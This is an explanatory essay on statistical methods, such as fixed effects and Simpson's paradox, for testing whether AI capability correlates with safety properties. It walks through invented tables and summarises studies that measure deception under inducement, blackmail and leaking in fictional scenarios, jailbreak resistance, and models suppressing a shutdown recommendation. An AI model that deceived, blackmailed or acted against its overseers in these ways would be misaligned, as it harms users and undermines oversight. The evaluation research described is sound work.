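# Controlling for model and task differences when testing whether AI capability and alignment-relevant properties are linked

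## The question, the data and the usual correlation across models

Developers and outside researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks measure capability, meaning how well a model does tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. Others measure an alignment-relevant property, meaning a behaviour that bears on safety, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests, or whether the reasoning a model writes out matches the process that produced its answer. With both kinds of score for the same models, researchers can check whether more capable models do better or worse on the property.

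If honesty rises with capability, ordinary progress will make models more honest, and a developer who advertises a higher honesty score may only have trained a larger model. Each generation of models will need more correction than the last if honesty falls instead.

Published studies report positive, negative and near-zero correlations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models about the same facts twice, once neutrally to establish what the model believes and once under pressure to state something false. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with factual accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards harmful actions, safety was almost uncorrelated with general quality as users rate it (0.10). In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured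 capability as the average of two knowledge tests. It correlated positively with success at multi-step retail tasks (0.60) and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

The studies disagree partly because they measured different properties. The method may also contribute, since each of these figures comes from comparing whole models, which differ in many ways besides capability.

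### A table of models by tasks

The data for a more careful answer form a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. A task is a benchmark, a subject area or a scenario on which researchers score several models. Each cell holds one model's capability score and property score on one task.

The data in the table below are invented. Four models from two developers, X and Y, answer questions in three subjects. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions the model gets right. The second is an honesty score, the percentage of the model's statements under pressure that agree with what it says without pressure.

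| Model | Developer | Geography | Medicine | Law | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 67 / 64 | 55 / 63 | 46 / 59 | 56 / 62 |
| B | X | 67 / 65 | 64 / 60 | 55 / 55 | 62 / 60 |
| C | Y | 83 / 78 | 71 / 75 | 68 / 69 | 74 / 74 |
| D | Y | 87 / 77 | 82 / 70 | 71 / 69 | 80 / 72 |
| Task mean | | 76 / 71 | 68 / 67 | 60 / 63 | 68 / 67 |

One real table of this shape comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, giving 100 cells. The capability score in each cell is accuracy on 500 general-knowledge questions, which are the same in every language. One of the property scores is cultural sensitivity, which is how often the model detects a local taboo, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, that the testers have hidden in an ordinary request.

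### Correlation, slope, residual and fixed effect

The usual analysis ignores the individual cells and works with the model means in the last column. Write x for a model's capability and y for its honesty, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages over models. The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top of the fraction grows when models above average on capability are also above average on honesty. The bottom rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, where 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. For the four invented models, the top is 204 and the bottom is √(360 × 148), about 231, so r is 0.88.

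A rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, applies the same formula to places in an ordering. On capability the order from lowest to highest is A, B, C, D. On honesty it is B, A, D, C. The rank correlation is 0.6, well below 0.88, because ranking removes the wide gap between the two developers and leaves only the order, in which each developer's models have swapped places. Researchers who compare benchmarks often prefer ranks because benchmark scores flatten out as models approach full marks, so the relation between two benchmarks is seldom a straight line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this reason for using them.

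A correlation has no units, so it doesn't show how many points of honesty go with a point of capability. To find that, we fit a regression, which here is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the four points. The line is honesty = 28.5 + 0.57 × capability. Its slope, 0.57, means that models one point higher on capability are, on average, 0.57 points higher on honesty. For model B, the line predicts an honesty of 63.6, and the actual value is 60. The observed value minus the predicted value, −3.6, is B's residual.

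A fixed effect is a separate constant for each model or task that absorbs everything about it that adds the same amount to all its cells. For example, average honesty over the whole table is 67. Model B averages 7 points lower over its three tasks, and law averages 4 points lower over the four models, so the constants predict 67 − 7 − 4 = 56 for B on law. The actual value is 55, which leaves a residual of −1. For capability, the same arithmetic predicts 68 − 6 − 8 = 54, and the actual value is 55, a residual of +1. B is therefore slightly more capable and slightly less honest on law than we would predict from B's and law's averages. An association between these two sets of residuals over all twelve cells can't come from B being a weak model or law being a hard subject.

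The adjustment can matter a lot on real data. Across Choi and colleagues' 100 cells, the correlation between general knowledge and cultural sensitivity was +0.84, but it fell to +0.23 after they subtracted the model and language means from both scores.

### The 2024 procedure

Most work on the question has used no such constants. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the procedure that became standard. They worried that developers could present capability gains as safety gains, which they called safetywashing, and they wanted a test to identify the safety benchmarks that make this easy.

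They began with a matrix of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. These included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). They standardised each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate the rest.

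Next they took the first principal component, which is a weighted sum of the twelve standardised scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as far as possible. The squares of the weights must add to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread. Each model's sum is its capability score. Among the chat models, the scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

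Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation across models between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant safer. They ran the whole procedure separately on 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance in scores on the twelve capability benchmarks for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models. One number per model was therefore a fair summary of the twelve benchmarks, though it missed more than a quarter of the variance among chat models.

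Some of their results for chat models follow. They print correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means a coefficient of 0.787.

| Safety benchmark | Behaviour it scores | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | conversation over several turns, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
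| Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

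For comparison, they cited the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests designed to measure much the same thing, which correlate at 81.5%. The correlations among their own capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. They argued that a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. They treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability.

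The 40% line is a rough convention. It has no counterpart on the negative side, and the paper describes MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% as low even though it is further from zero than 40% is. The sample is also small. If 26 unrelated models gave a correlation of 0.40, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.7, so benchmarks just under and just over the line may have the same true correlation.

How a property is scored can also change whether it appears linked to capability. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways using the same models and MMLU questions. The Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a pure calibration error correlated at 20.1%.

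The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the coefficients may not hold for current systems. The division between capability and safety benchmarks has also shifted. *Safetywashing* treated Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, as an alignment benchmark, but a year later *PropensityBench* used its ratings to measure capability. Researchers still use the study's design, though they dispute what the uncontrolled correlation is good for. Wang and colleagues rank-correlated safety scores with a capability composite in 2026, and many benchmark papers that plot safety against capability use a modified version of the design.

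### The developer's mark on the scores

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, shows one thing that a single capability number leaves out. The group took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled in missing scores from the most similar entries, and extracted principal components. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average over benchmarks.

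That share depends heavily on what goes into the table. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a factor analysis (a close relative of principal components) of 156 models on ten benchmarks found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two older factor analyses, one that found three factors and another that found one.

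The second component gave positive weight to benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or works through a long assignment, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the component "borderline significant" compared with random data of the same shape, so it is modest evidence on its own, but it fits Anthropic's publicly known focus on coding agents. Two models with the same general capability score can have different strengths and weaknesses, and knowing who made them helps predict the difference.

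Developers seem to affect the property scores too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found that refusal rates varied less within model families than between them. The small Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models both refused many harmless prompts (6.6% and 8.6%) and almost never complied with harmful ones. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation tested. With so few generations per family, the result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts), but the pattern is what one would expect if each developer reuses its training recipe across releases.

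Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* were sizes of a single release, Qwen1.5. Because they share a recipe, they are not eight independent pieces of evidence about capability and safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of 53 models from 31 families, by resampling whole families instead of single models when they estimated the uncertainty of their correlations. Correlations from small panels are unreliable even apart from family ties. Wang and colleagues at first saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 over seven models. Over 18 models it was +0.02, and when they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

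More models would solve that last problem, but they would not remove the developer's influence. In the invented table, the correlation of 0.88 comes from the gap between X's models and Y's, and within each developer the more capable model is less honest. Y may have more capable models and, for separate reasons, a better method of training for honesty. Even four hundred points with the same pattern could not distinguish that from an effect of capability itself. Release date and training compute raise the same difficulty, since Epoch AI notes that both are strongly correlated with general capability. Each model supplies only one point to the correlation, so any other difference between models can be confounded with capability.

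## Why a pooled correlation can mislead

Testing ten models on ten tasks gives a table of a hundred cells, one for each model on each task. A pooled correlation relates capability to the alignment-relevant property across all hundred cells, ignoring which model and which task each comes from. This gives more data points than using one per model, but the cells still come from only ten models, and whatever sets one model apart from the others can affect all ten of its cells.

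We can follow the arithmetic by hand in a second invented table, which is smaller than the first and has rounder averages. The capability score again comes first in each cell, and a higher property score is better.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 54 / 53 | 38 / 51 | 28 / 46 | 40 / 50 |
| M2 | 68 / 66 | 64 / 58 | 48 / 56 | 60 / 60 |
| M3 | 88 / 76 | 78 / 71 | 74 / 63 | 80 / 70 |
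| Task mean | 70 / 65 | 60 / 60 | 50 / 55 | 60 / 60 |

Across the nine cells, the pooled correlation is 0.95, which is stronger than in most real datasets. The pooled slope is +0.48, so cells that score ten points higher on capability tend to score about five points higher on the property.

Subtracting the model and task averages, as for model B on law, leaves each cell with one remainder for capability and one for the property. M1 on Task 1 scores 54 on capability against an expected 50, a remainder of +4, and 53 on the property against an expected 55, a remainder of −2. The two remainders have opposite signs in all nine cells.

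### Three slopes in one

The pooled slope is the sum of products divided by the sum of squares:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Each distance from the overall mean has three parts, one for the model, one for the task and the remainder. For M1's capability on Task 1, they are −20, +10 and +4, which add up to −6. If we put the three parts into the top of the fraction and multiply out, we get nine kinds of product. Six of them pair different parts, such as the model part of capability with the task part of the property. Over the whole table each of these six adds up to zero, because a model's part is the same all along its row, while the task parts and the remainders each cancel out along the row. The remainders also cancel out down each column. (This needs a complete table, in which every model has a score on every task.) Only the products of like with like survive, so

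b = w₁ × b(between models) + w₂ × b(between tasks) + w₃ × b(within cells)

Each b on the right is the slope we would get from that part alone, and each weight w is that part's share of the squared variation in capability. The invented table gives the following values.

| Part | Squared variation in capability | Share | Sum of products | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 2,400 | 78% | 1,200 | +0.5 |
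| Between tasks | 600 | 20% | 300 | +0.5 |
| Within cells | 72 | 2% | −36 | −0.5 |
| Pooled | 3,072 | 100% | 1,464 | +0.48 |

The within-cell slope is the residual association, and a regression with a constant for each model and each task yields its −0.5 directly.

The three slopes measure different things. Kropko and Kubinec (2020), in *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models*, make this point about tables of countries by years. Whether richer countries are more democratic than poorer ones in a given year is a different question from whether a country becomes more democratic as it gets richer. For AI models, the between-model slope shows whether models that are more capable overall also behave better overall. The between-task slope shows whether models behave better on easier tasks. The within-cell slope shows whether a model behaves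 better on the tasks where it does unusually well, given its own average and the task's. Kropko and Kubinec warn that researchers who remove both sets of averages often don't realise they are asking this last question.

The pooled slope averages the three slopes, with weights that depend on which models and tasks the researchers chose. Adding a very weak model increases the between-model share, even if the other models stay the same.

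The within-cell slope has a weight of only 2%, so it hardly affects the pooled slope. Suppose we reverse the sign of all nine property remainders, so that M1's property scores become 57, 49 and 44 and the other rows change in the same way. The within-cell slope goes from −0.5 to +0.5, which reverses the conclusion about the residual association. But the pooled slope only goes from 0.48 to 0.50, and the pooled correlation from 0.95 to 1.00. The pooled slope would reach zero only if the within-cell slope were about −21, which no set of percentages with these averages can produce. Someone who knew only the pooled figure would therefore know almost nothing about the residual association, including its sign.

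In epidemiology, a rule of thumb for data with one kind of group is that the total slope will be very close to the between-group slope if more than about 70% of the variation lies between groups. The rule appears in *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* (Genser, Teles and colleagues, 2015), which writes the total slope as the same sort of weighted average. In the invented table, 78% of the variation lies between models. Real panels that run from small open models to the largest commercial ones may well be similar, since researchers usually pick models to cover a wide range of capability.

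### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association reverses when we divide the data into groups. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, use typing as an example. Fast typists tend to make fewer typos than slow typists because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more typos when typing faster.

With a single grouping, the split has two terms, one between groups and one within them. The pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the within-group correlation when the two terms have opposite signs and the between-group term is larger in magnitude. For the four models from developers X and Y in the earlier table, the slope is +0.67 between developers and −0.33 within each developer. Differences between developers account for 90% of the variation in capability and differences within them for the other 10%. Weighting the slopes by these shares gives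 +0.57, the slope of the fitted line.

The reversal is harder to find in the nine-cell table because the slope turns negative only when we remove both model and task differences. The property rises with capability in every row and every column, so a researcher who ran the usual check of plotting each model separately would see three rising lines and conclude that the relationship was positive. Looking at one model at a time removes the differences between models but leaves those between tasks, and the average slope is still +0.39. Looking at one task at a time gives +0.47.

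Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation in which the association reversed completely in only 1.67% of random tables of counts. That figure is a poor guide to AI benchmarks, where capability is correlated with many other variables. A reversal is also only the most visible form of the problem. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, point out that controlling for a further variable can also weaken or strengthen an association.

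The within-group slope is not always the right one. Genser and colleagues studied 25,817 adults in six American water districts, some with heavy pollution from the industrial chemical PFOA. People with more PFOA in their blood tended to have more lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. This association appeared within districts but not between them, although the districts differed greatly in exposure. Genser and colleagues suspected that the within-district association was the misleading one, because personal differences, such as how someone's body processes the chemical, could have produced it. When the within-group and between-group slopes disagree, something besides the variable of interest is probably affecting at least one of them, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

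### Two multilingual cases

Two studies of African languages show how much pooling can mislead on real data. Both concern multilingual performance rather than alignment, but their tables have the same structure as tables of alignment results.

When a language has little labelled data, developers often train a model on a task in another language and hope the skill will transfer. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tests whether a model's internal representations predict how well the skill carries over. The measure, called the cosine gap, is the similarity between the model's representations of a sentence and its translation, minus the similarity between its representations of two arbitrary sentences. The study covered three models and 132 language pairs, and used the task of finding names and dates in text.

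Over all 396 points, the rank correlation between the cosine gap and success was −0.18. Inside the three models it was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51. The model averages explain the reversal:

| Model | Correlation inside the model | Average cosine gap | Average success (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |

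AfriBERTa has by far the widest gap and the worst results, which is enough to make the pooled correlation negative. (Rank correlations don't split into exact weighted parts as slopes do, but the mechanism is the same.) The sample size of 396 is therefore misleading, because the negative sign comes from a comparison of three models. With AfriBERTa, picking the source language with the widest gap found the best source for half of the target languages, against 9% by chance. A developer who believed the pooled correlation would have picked the one with the narrowest gap.

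In the other study, *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026), the groups are 15 languages. In each of its 9,000 examples, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study tests whether statistics of a model's internal vectors for each example predict which examples benefit from a larger model, measured by the rise in the probability given to the correct answer. The table shows correlations for two of these statistics, after controlling for the smaller model's confidence and the length of the text.

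| Statistic | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (how widely the vectors spread in direction) | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank (how many dimensions the vectors use) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Pooling created most of the association with angular dispersion and hid the one with effective rank. Someone who screened predictors by their pooled correlations would have kept angular dispersion and discarded effective rank, the better predictor within languages. Neither association is large, though, and neither statistic was much use for deciding when to call the larger model.

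Ogunade recommends reporting the share of variance between groups next to any pooled correlation, which is easy to do and worth copying. He also hoped to show that this share predicts how far pooling distorts a correlation, and added a third model to test the idea. The relation was +0.415 over 27 statistics, but the 95% interval ran from −0.031 to +0.737, and nearly all of the relation came from one of the three models. Such a rule would be unreliable, probably because the distortion also depends on how much the slopes differ. The pooled slope differs from the within-group slope by the between-group share multiplied by the difference between the between-group and within-group slopes, so a large share does not distort the slope if those two are equal.

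### Deception and incoherence

Alignment data have the same problem and a further one, because the association itself can change from task to task.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured deception by nine models from five developers. Its 1,532 assignments fall into three families: using tools and reporting the results, coding, and long projects with several stages. Each assignment has a neutral version and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a deadline, a reward or a lax check. The study measured capability by scores on the closest public benchmark for each family.

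In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less under inducement, while in coding there was a weak trend the other way. In the long projects, so many models deceived nearly every time that there was little variation for capability to explain. Nine models are too few to be confident about the coding trend, but the rates differ sharply between tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of induced tool-use assignments and 22% of coding ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% and 68%. Across all nine models, the published rates for tool use and coding correlate at −0.17, so a model's rate in one barely predicts its rate in the other.

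A pooled correlation over these 27 cells would be very hard to interpret because it would average a negative slope with a weakly positive one. It would also include a meaningless between-task slope, since each family uses a different capability benchmark and the average score on each depends on how hard its designers made it.

The Xu study compares models from different developers, so perhaps the developers account for the change of sign. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar dependence on the task within a single family. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving erratically. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

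error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of increasing size, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions. A larger model can therefore be both more accurate and more incoherent. If bias² falls from 20 to 8 and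 variance from 20 to 12, total error halves while incoherence rises from 50% to 60%.

Hägele and colleagues summarize the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent". A single coefficient for "scale and incoherence" would depend on the proportion of hard questions in the benchmark. Removing model and task averages doesn't fix this, because the within-cell slope is itself an average over tasks and may be near zero when two real slopes in opposite directions cancel out.

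### What else differs between models

In a typical panel, most of the variation in capability lies between models, so other differences between models can distort a pooled correlation. Four of these differences come up often.

The most obvious confounder is the developer. In Xu and colleagues' results, two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, have different capability scores but nearly the same rates of induced deception (36% for both in tool use, 68% and 64% in coding). GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol, which come from different developers, have similar capability scores on long projects but deceived in 94% and 48% of the induced cases.

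Developers use post-training to turn a base model into a chat model and teach it to refuse some requests. This can change an alignment-relevant property a great deal without making the model more capable. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use assignments with one to four inducements at once. Between one inducement and four, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, probably because its safety training makes it refuse when manipulation is obvious. The model was the same throughout, so its capability was constant. Two developers with equally capable models may have trained them to refuse at very different points.

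Release date matters partly because newer models have different training data, which may include the benchmark itself. Ogunade found that 1,047 of the 1,050 English examples in his benchmark also appear word for word in an older one. One model that had trained on some version of the older benchmark got every English test question right, but only 52% of those in the 15 African languages. He could not confirm that it had seen the test questions, but that seems the best explanation.

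Reasoning mode is whether, and for how long, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many recent models can do this and older ones often can't, so a comparison of capability may partly be a comparison of reasoning modes. Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. When they split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate. But instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

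A constant for each model removes these differences only to the extent that they add the same amount on every task. For example, training on leaked English questions raises a model's score only in English, and whatever makes Claude Sonnet 5 deceive more than DeepSeek V4-Pro in coding doesn't have that effect in tool use. Differences that vary by task in this way remain in the within-cell slope.

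## Choosing the comparison and the capability measure

A researcher has to choose the question before choosing what to control for, because the right slope depends on the question. Three questions come up most often, and the last column of the table gives the slope for each, using the invented models A to D from developers X and Y.

| Question | What to compare | Constants in the regression | Slope |
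|---|---|---|---|
| Will the property change as models improve in the ordinary way? | Whole models | None | +0.57 |
| Does it change with capability inside one developer's line? | Models from the same developer | One per developer | −0.33 |
| Does a model show more of it on tasks where it is unusually strong? | Cells | One per model and one per task | −0.50 |

All three answers are correct. A customer who picks a stronger model from the whole market should expect more honesty, while an engineer who plans to scale up developer X's existing recipe should expect less.

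### The case for the uncontrolled correlation

Comparing whole models without constants suits forecasting, and adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on *Safetywashing*, defend it on that ground. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises safety researchers to work on problems "that aren't solved with scale", because capability researchers will deliver any property that improves whenever models do, and safety effort does more good elsewhere. The alternative to measuring these correlations was to argue in advance about which properties would come with capability, and the paper found that such arguments predicted the measured correlations poorly.

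For a forecast, it doesn't matter why a property rises with capability. If each generation of models has been both more capable and better trained for safety, the next one probably will be too. Controlling for the safety training would remove part of what we want to predict.

A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that the correlation reflects how AI progress has gone so far more than any property of the benchmark. More capable models came out later, when developers presumably had more safety research to draw on. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from new models, benchmarks for that knowledge would start to correlate positively with capability. A benchmark's designers could also lower its correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

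In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations show no "intrinsic or causal connection" between capability and a safety benchmark. They depend on the capability benchmarks and the set of models, and they may not persist once developers adopt new safety techniques. He still thought they were a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models grow. He added that the method makes the most sense for models trained with the same techniques, or even within one family. This is close to the comparison within one developer's line of models.

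I think correlations can still be used for forecasting despite this concession, but any particular forecast may go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking in their first 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models they added in 2026, and −0.16 across all 40. The change may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78, but the first correlation would have been little help in predicting the results for the next 19 models.

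A forecast also needs the slope of the score against capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability. If the scores of the safest and least safe models differ by two points, even a correlation of 0.9 matters little in practice.

### When the model constant absorbs the capability score

Suppose a researcher wants to control for everything stable about each model but has only one capability score per model, as in *Safetywashing*. In the invented table of three models, that means 40 for M1, 60 for M2 and 80 for M3 on every task. The regression is

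property = model constant + task constant + b × capability

The models' average property scores are 50, 60 and 70. Whatever slope b we pick, we can choose model constants that reproduce those averages exactly:

| Slope b | Constant for M1 | Constant for M2 | Constant for M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 90 | 120 | 150 |

With b = −1, for example, M1's prediction is 90 − 40 = 50. All three rows give the same prediction in every cell, so the data cannot determine the slope. In the slope formula, subtracting M1's average from 40, 40 and 40 leaves only zeros, and the slope becomes 0/0. Adding models or tasks doesn't help. Parameter count, training compute and release date have the same problem, because each has one value per model.

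Statistical software can hide this. Some programs drop the capability score and print a warning. Others drop one of the model constants instead, depending on the order of the variables, and print a slope for capability. That slope is determined only by the two models without their own constant, no matter how many other models are in the table.

There are three ways out, and each changes the question a little.

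Choi and colleagues measured each model's general knowledge in each language. Across all model-language pairs, these scores correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks designed to make the model produce harmful output. After they removed the model and language means, the correlation was −0.03. So a model is not noticeably harder to attack in the languages where its general knowledge is unusually good, as one might expect from the first correlation alone.

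This solution requires capability scores that are comparable across tasks, as they roughly are when the tasks use translations of the same questions. It also requires models with real strengths and weaknesses, because otherwise the remainders are only noise. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve faster in categories where they lag but still keep advantages in particular categories, which suggests that some of the unevenness is real.

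**Family constants in place of model constants.** A constant for each developer or model family removes what its models share but leaves the differences in capability between them, so one score per model is enough. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking inside six developers' lines:

| Developer | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
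| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

The average, weighted by number of models, is −0.14. The individual figures are weaker evidence than they look. Four models in random order would give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve, and Anthropic's models all scored close to the maximum, so their order means little. Avoidance scores differ a great deal between developers, even among models of similar capability. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

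**An interaction with a task trait.** Model constants absorb capability's effect on the average property score, but not differences in that effect between tasks. Suppose Task 3 puts the models under time pressure and Task 1 does not. Between Task 1 and Task 3, the property falls by 7 points for M1, 10 for M2 and 13 for M3. Each extra point of capability therefore goes with an extra fall of 0.15 points under pressure, and we can estimate this interaction from one capability score per model.

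Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this design at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They put 23 models into 11 simulated work settings that gave them a chance to act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They varied 12 features of the settings independently and fitted a separate constant for every pairing of model and setting. The constants removed any overall difference in misbehaviour between weak and strong models, so the comparison across four capability groups covered only how each feature changed a model's behaviour.

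The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly when the AI and the humans had conflicting goals, though models varied a lot. This doesn't show whether more capable models misbehave more overall. Confounding is also still possible, because a developer's training could change how a model reacts to conflict, and a constant would not remove that effect. The researchers were less confident in the capability trends than in the effects on individual models.

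A related method replaces fixed effects with random effects, which are constants that the regression treats as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. This pulls the constants towards zero and makes it possible to estimate the slope of a model-level variable. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how capability carries over between languages, uses random effects for families, for models, and for the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Random effects also keep a family with many releases from counting as many independent observations. But the method assumes that the constants are unrelated to capability. If developers with more capable models also train harder for honesty, that assumption fails and the slope includes part of the developers' influence.

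### Shared base models

Using family constants requires deciding what counts as a family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is a DeepSeek release built on a Llama model from Meta. Grouping it by developer controls for DeepSeek's training methods, while grouping it by base model controls for what it inherited from Llama.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) argues for grouping models by base model. It traces 3,360 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models on six benchmarks, to their base models. In its causal diagram, the base model influences every capability, and fine-tuning then changes some of them. Two scores may therefore correlate across the whole leaderboard only because some base models are better at both.

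They also extracted the first three principal components separately for the descendants of eight common base models. The components were nearly the same for five of the eight, but clearly different for the descendants of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. When they hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants and estimated them, their errors were smaller using only that base model's descendants than using the whole leaderboard. So base models can differ in how benchmarks relate to one another as well as in their average scores. A constant for each base model adjusts for the differences in average scores, but the slopes may differ too.

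### Model identity and model size

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) contains a comparison that is easy to misread. Diep told 16 open-weight models to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asked where their expertise came from. Including two neutral prompts used for comparison, the experiment produced 19,200 responses. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of responses to the neutral prompts and 36.2% of responses in the professional roles, where the rate ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

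Diep fitted a regression to the 12,800 professional responses, controlling for the role and the question, and compared the effect of adding parameter count with that of adding model identity. Pseudo-R² measures how well a regression fits yes-or-no outcomes, from 0 for no better than the overall average to 1 for a perfect fit. Parameter count raised the adjusted pseudo-R² by 0.012, and model identity raised it by 0.380. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.018 and 0.359.)

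The 0.380 for identity includes whatever size contributes, since anyone who knows which model gave an answer can look up its parameter count. It also includes the effects of architecture, training data, release date and everything else that differs between the models. It therefore doesn't show that training matters about thirty times as much as size. Diep makes this point himself and does not credit the difference to training.

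Identity can also fit the data much more flexibly than size, because it adds 60 coefficients to the regression while size adds four. The adjustment for this is tiny because it depends on the number of responses. With 12,800 responses, 66 coefficients increase the unexplained share by only about 0.5% in relative terms. For a question about size, however, the sample is 16 models. Identity would have fitted the disclosure rates just as well if they had been assigned to the models at random.

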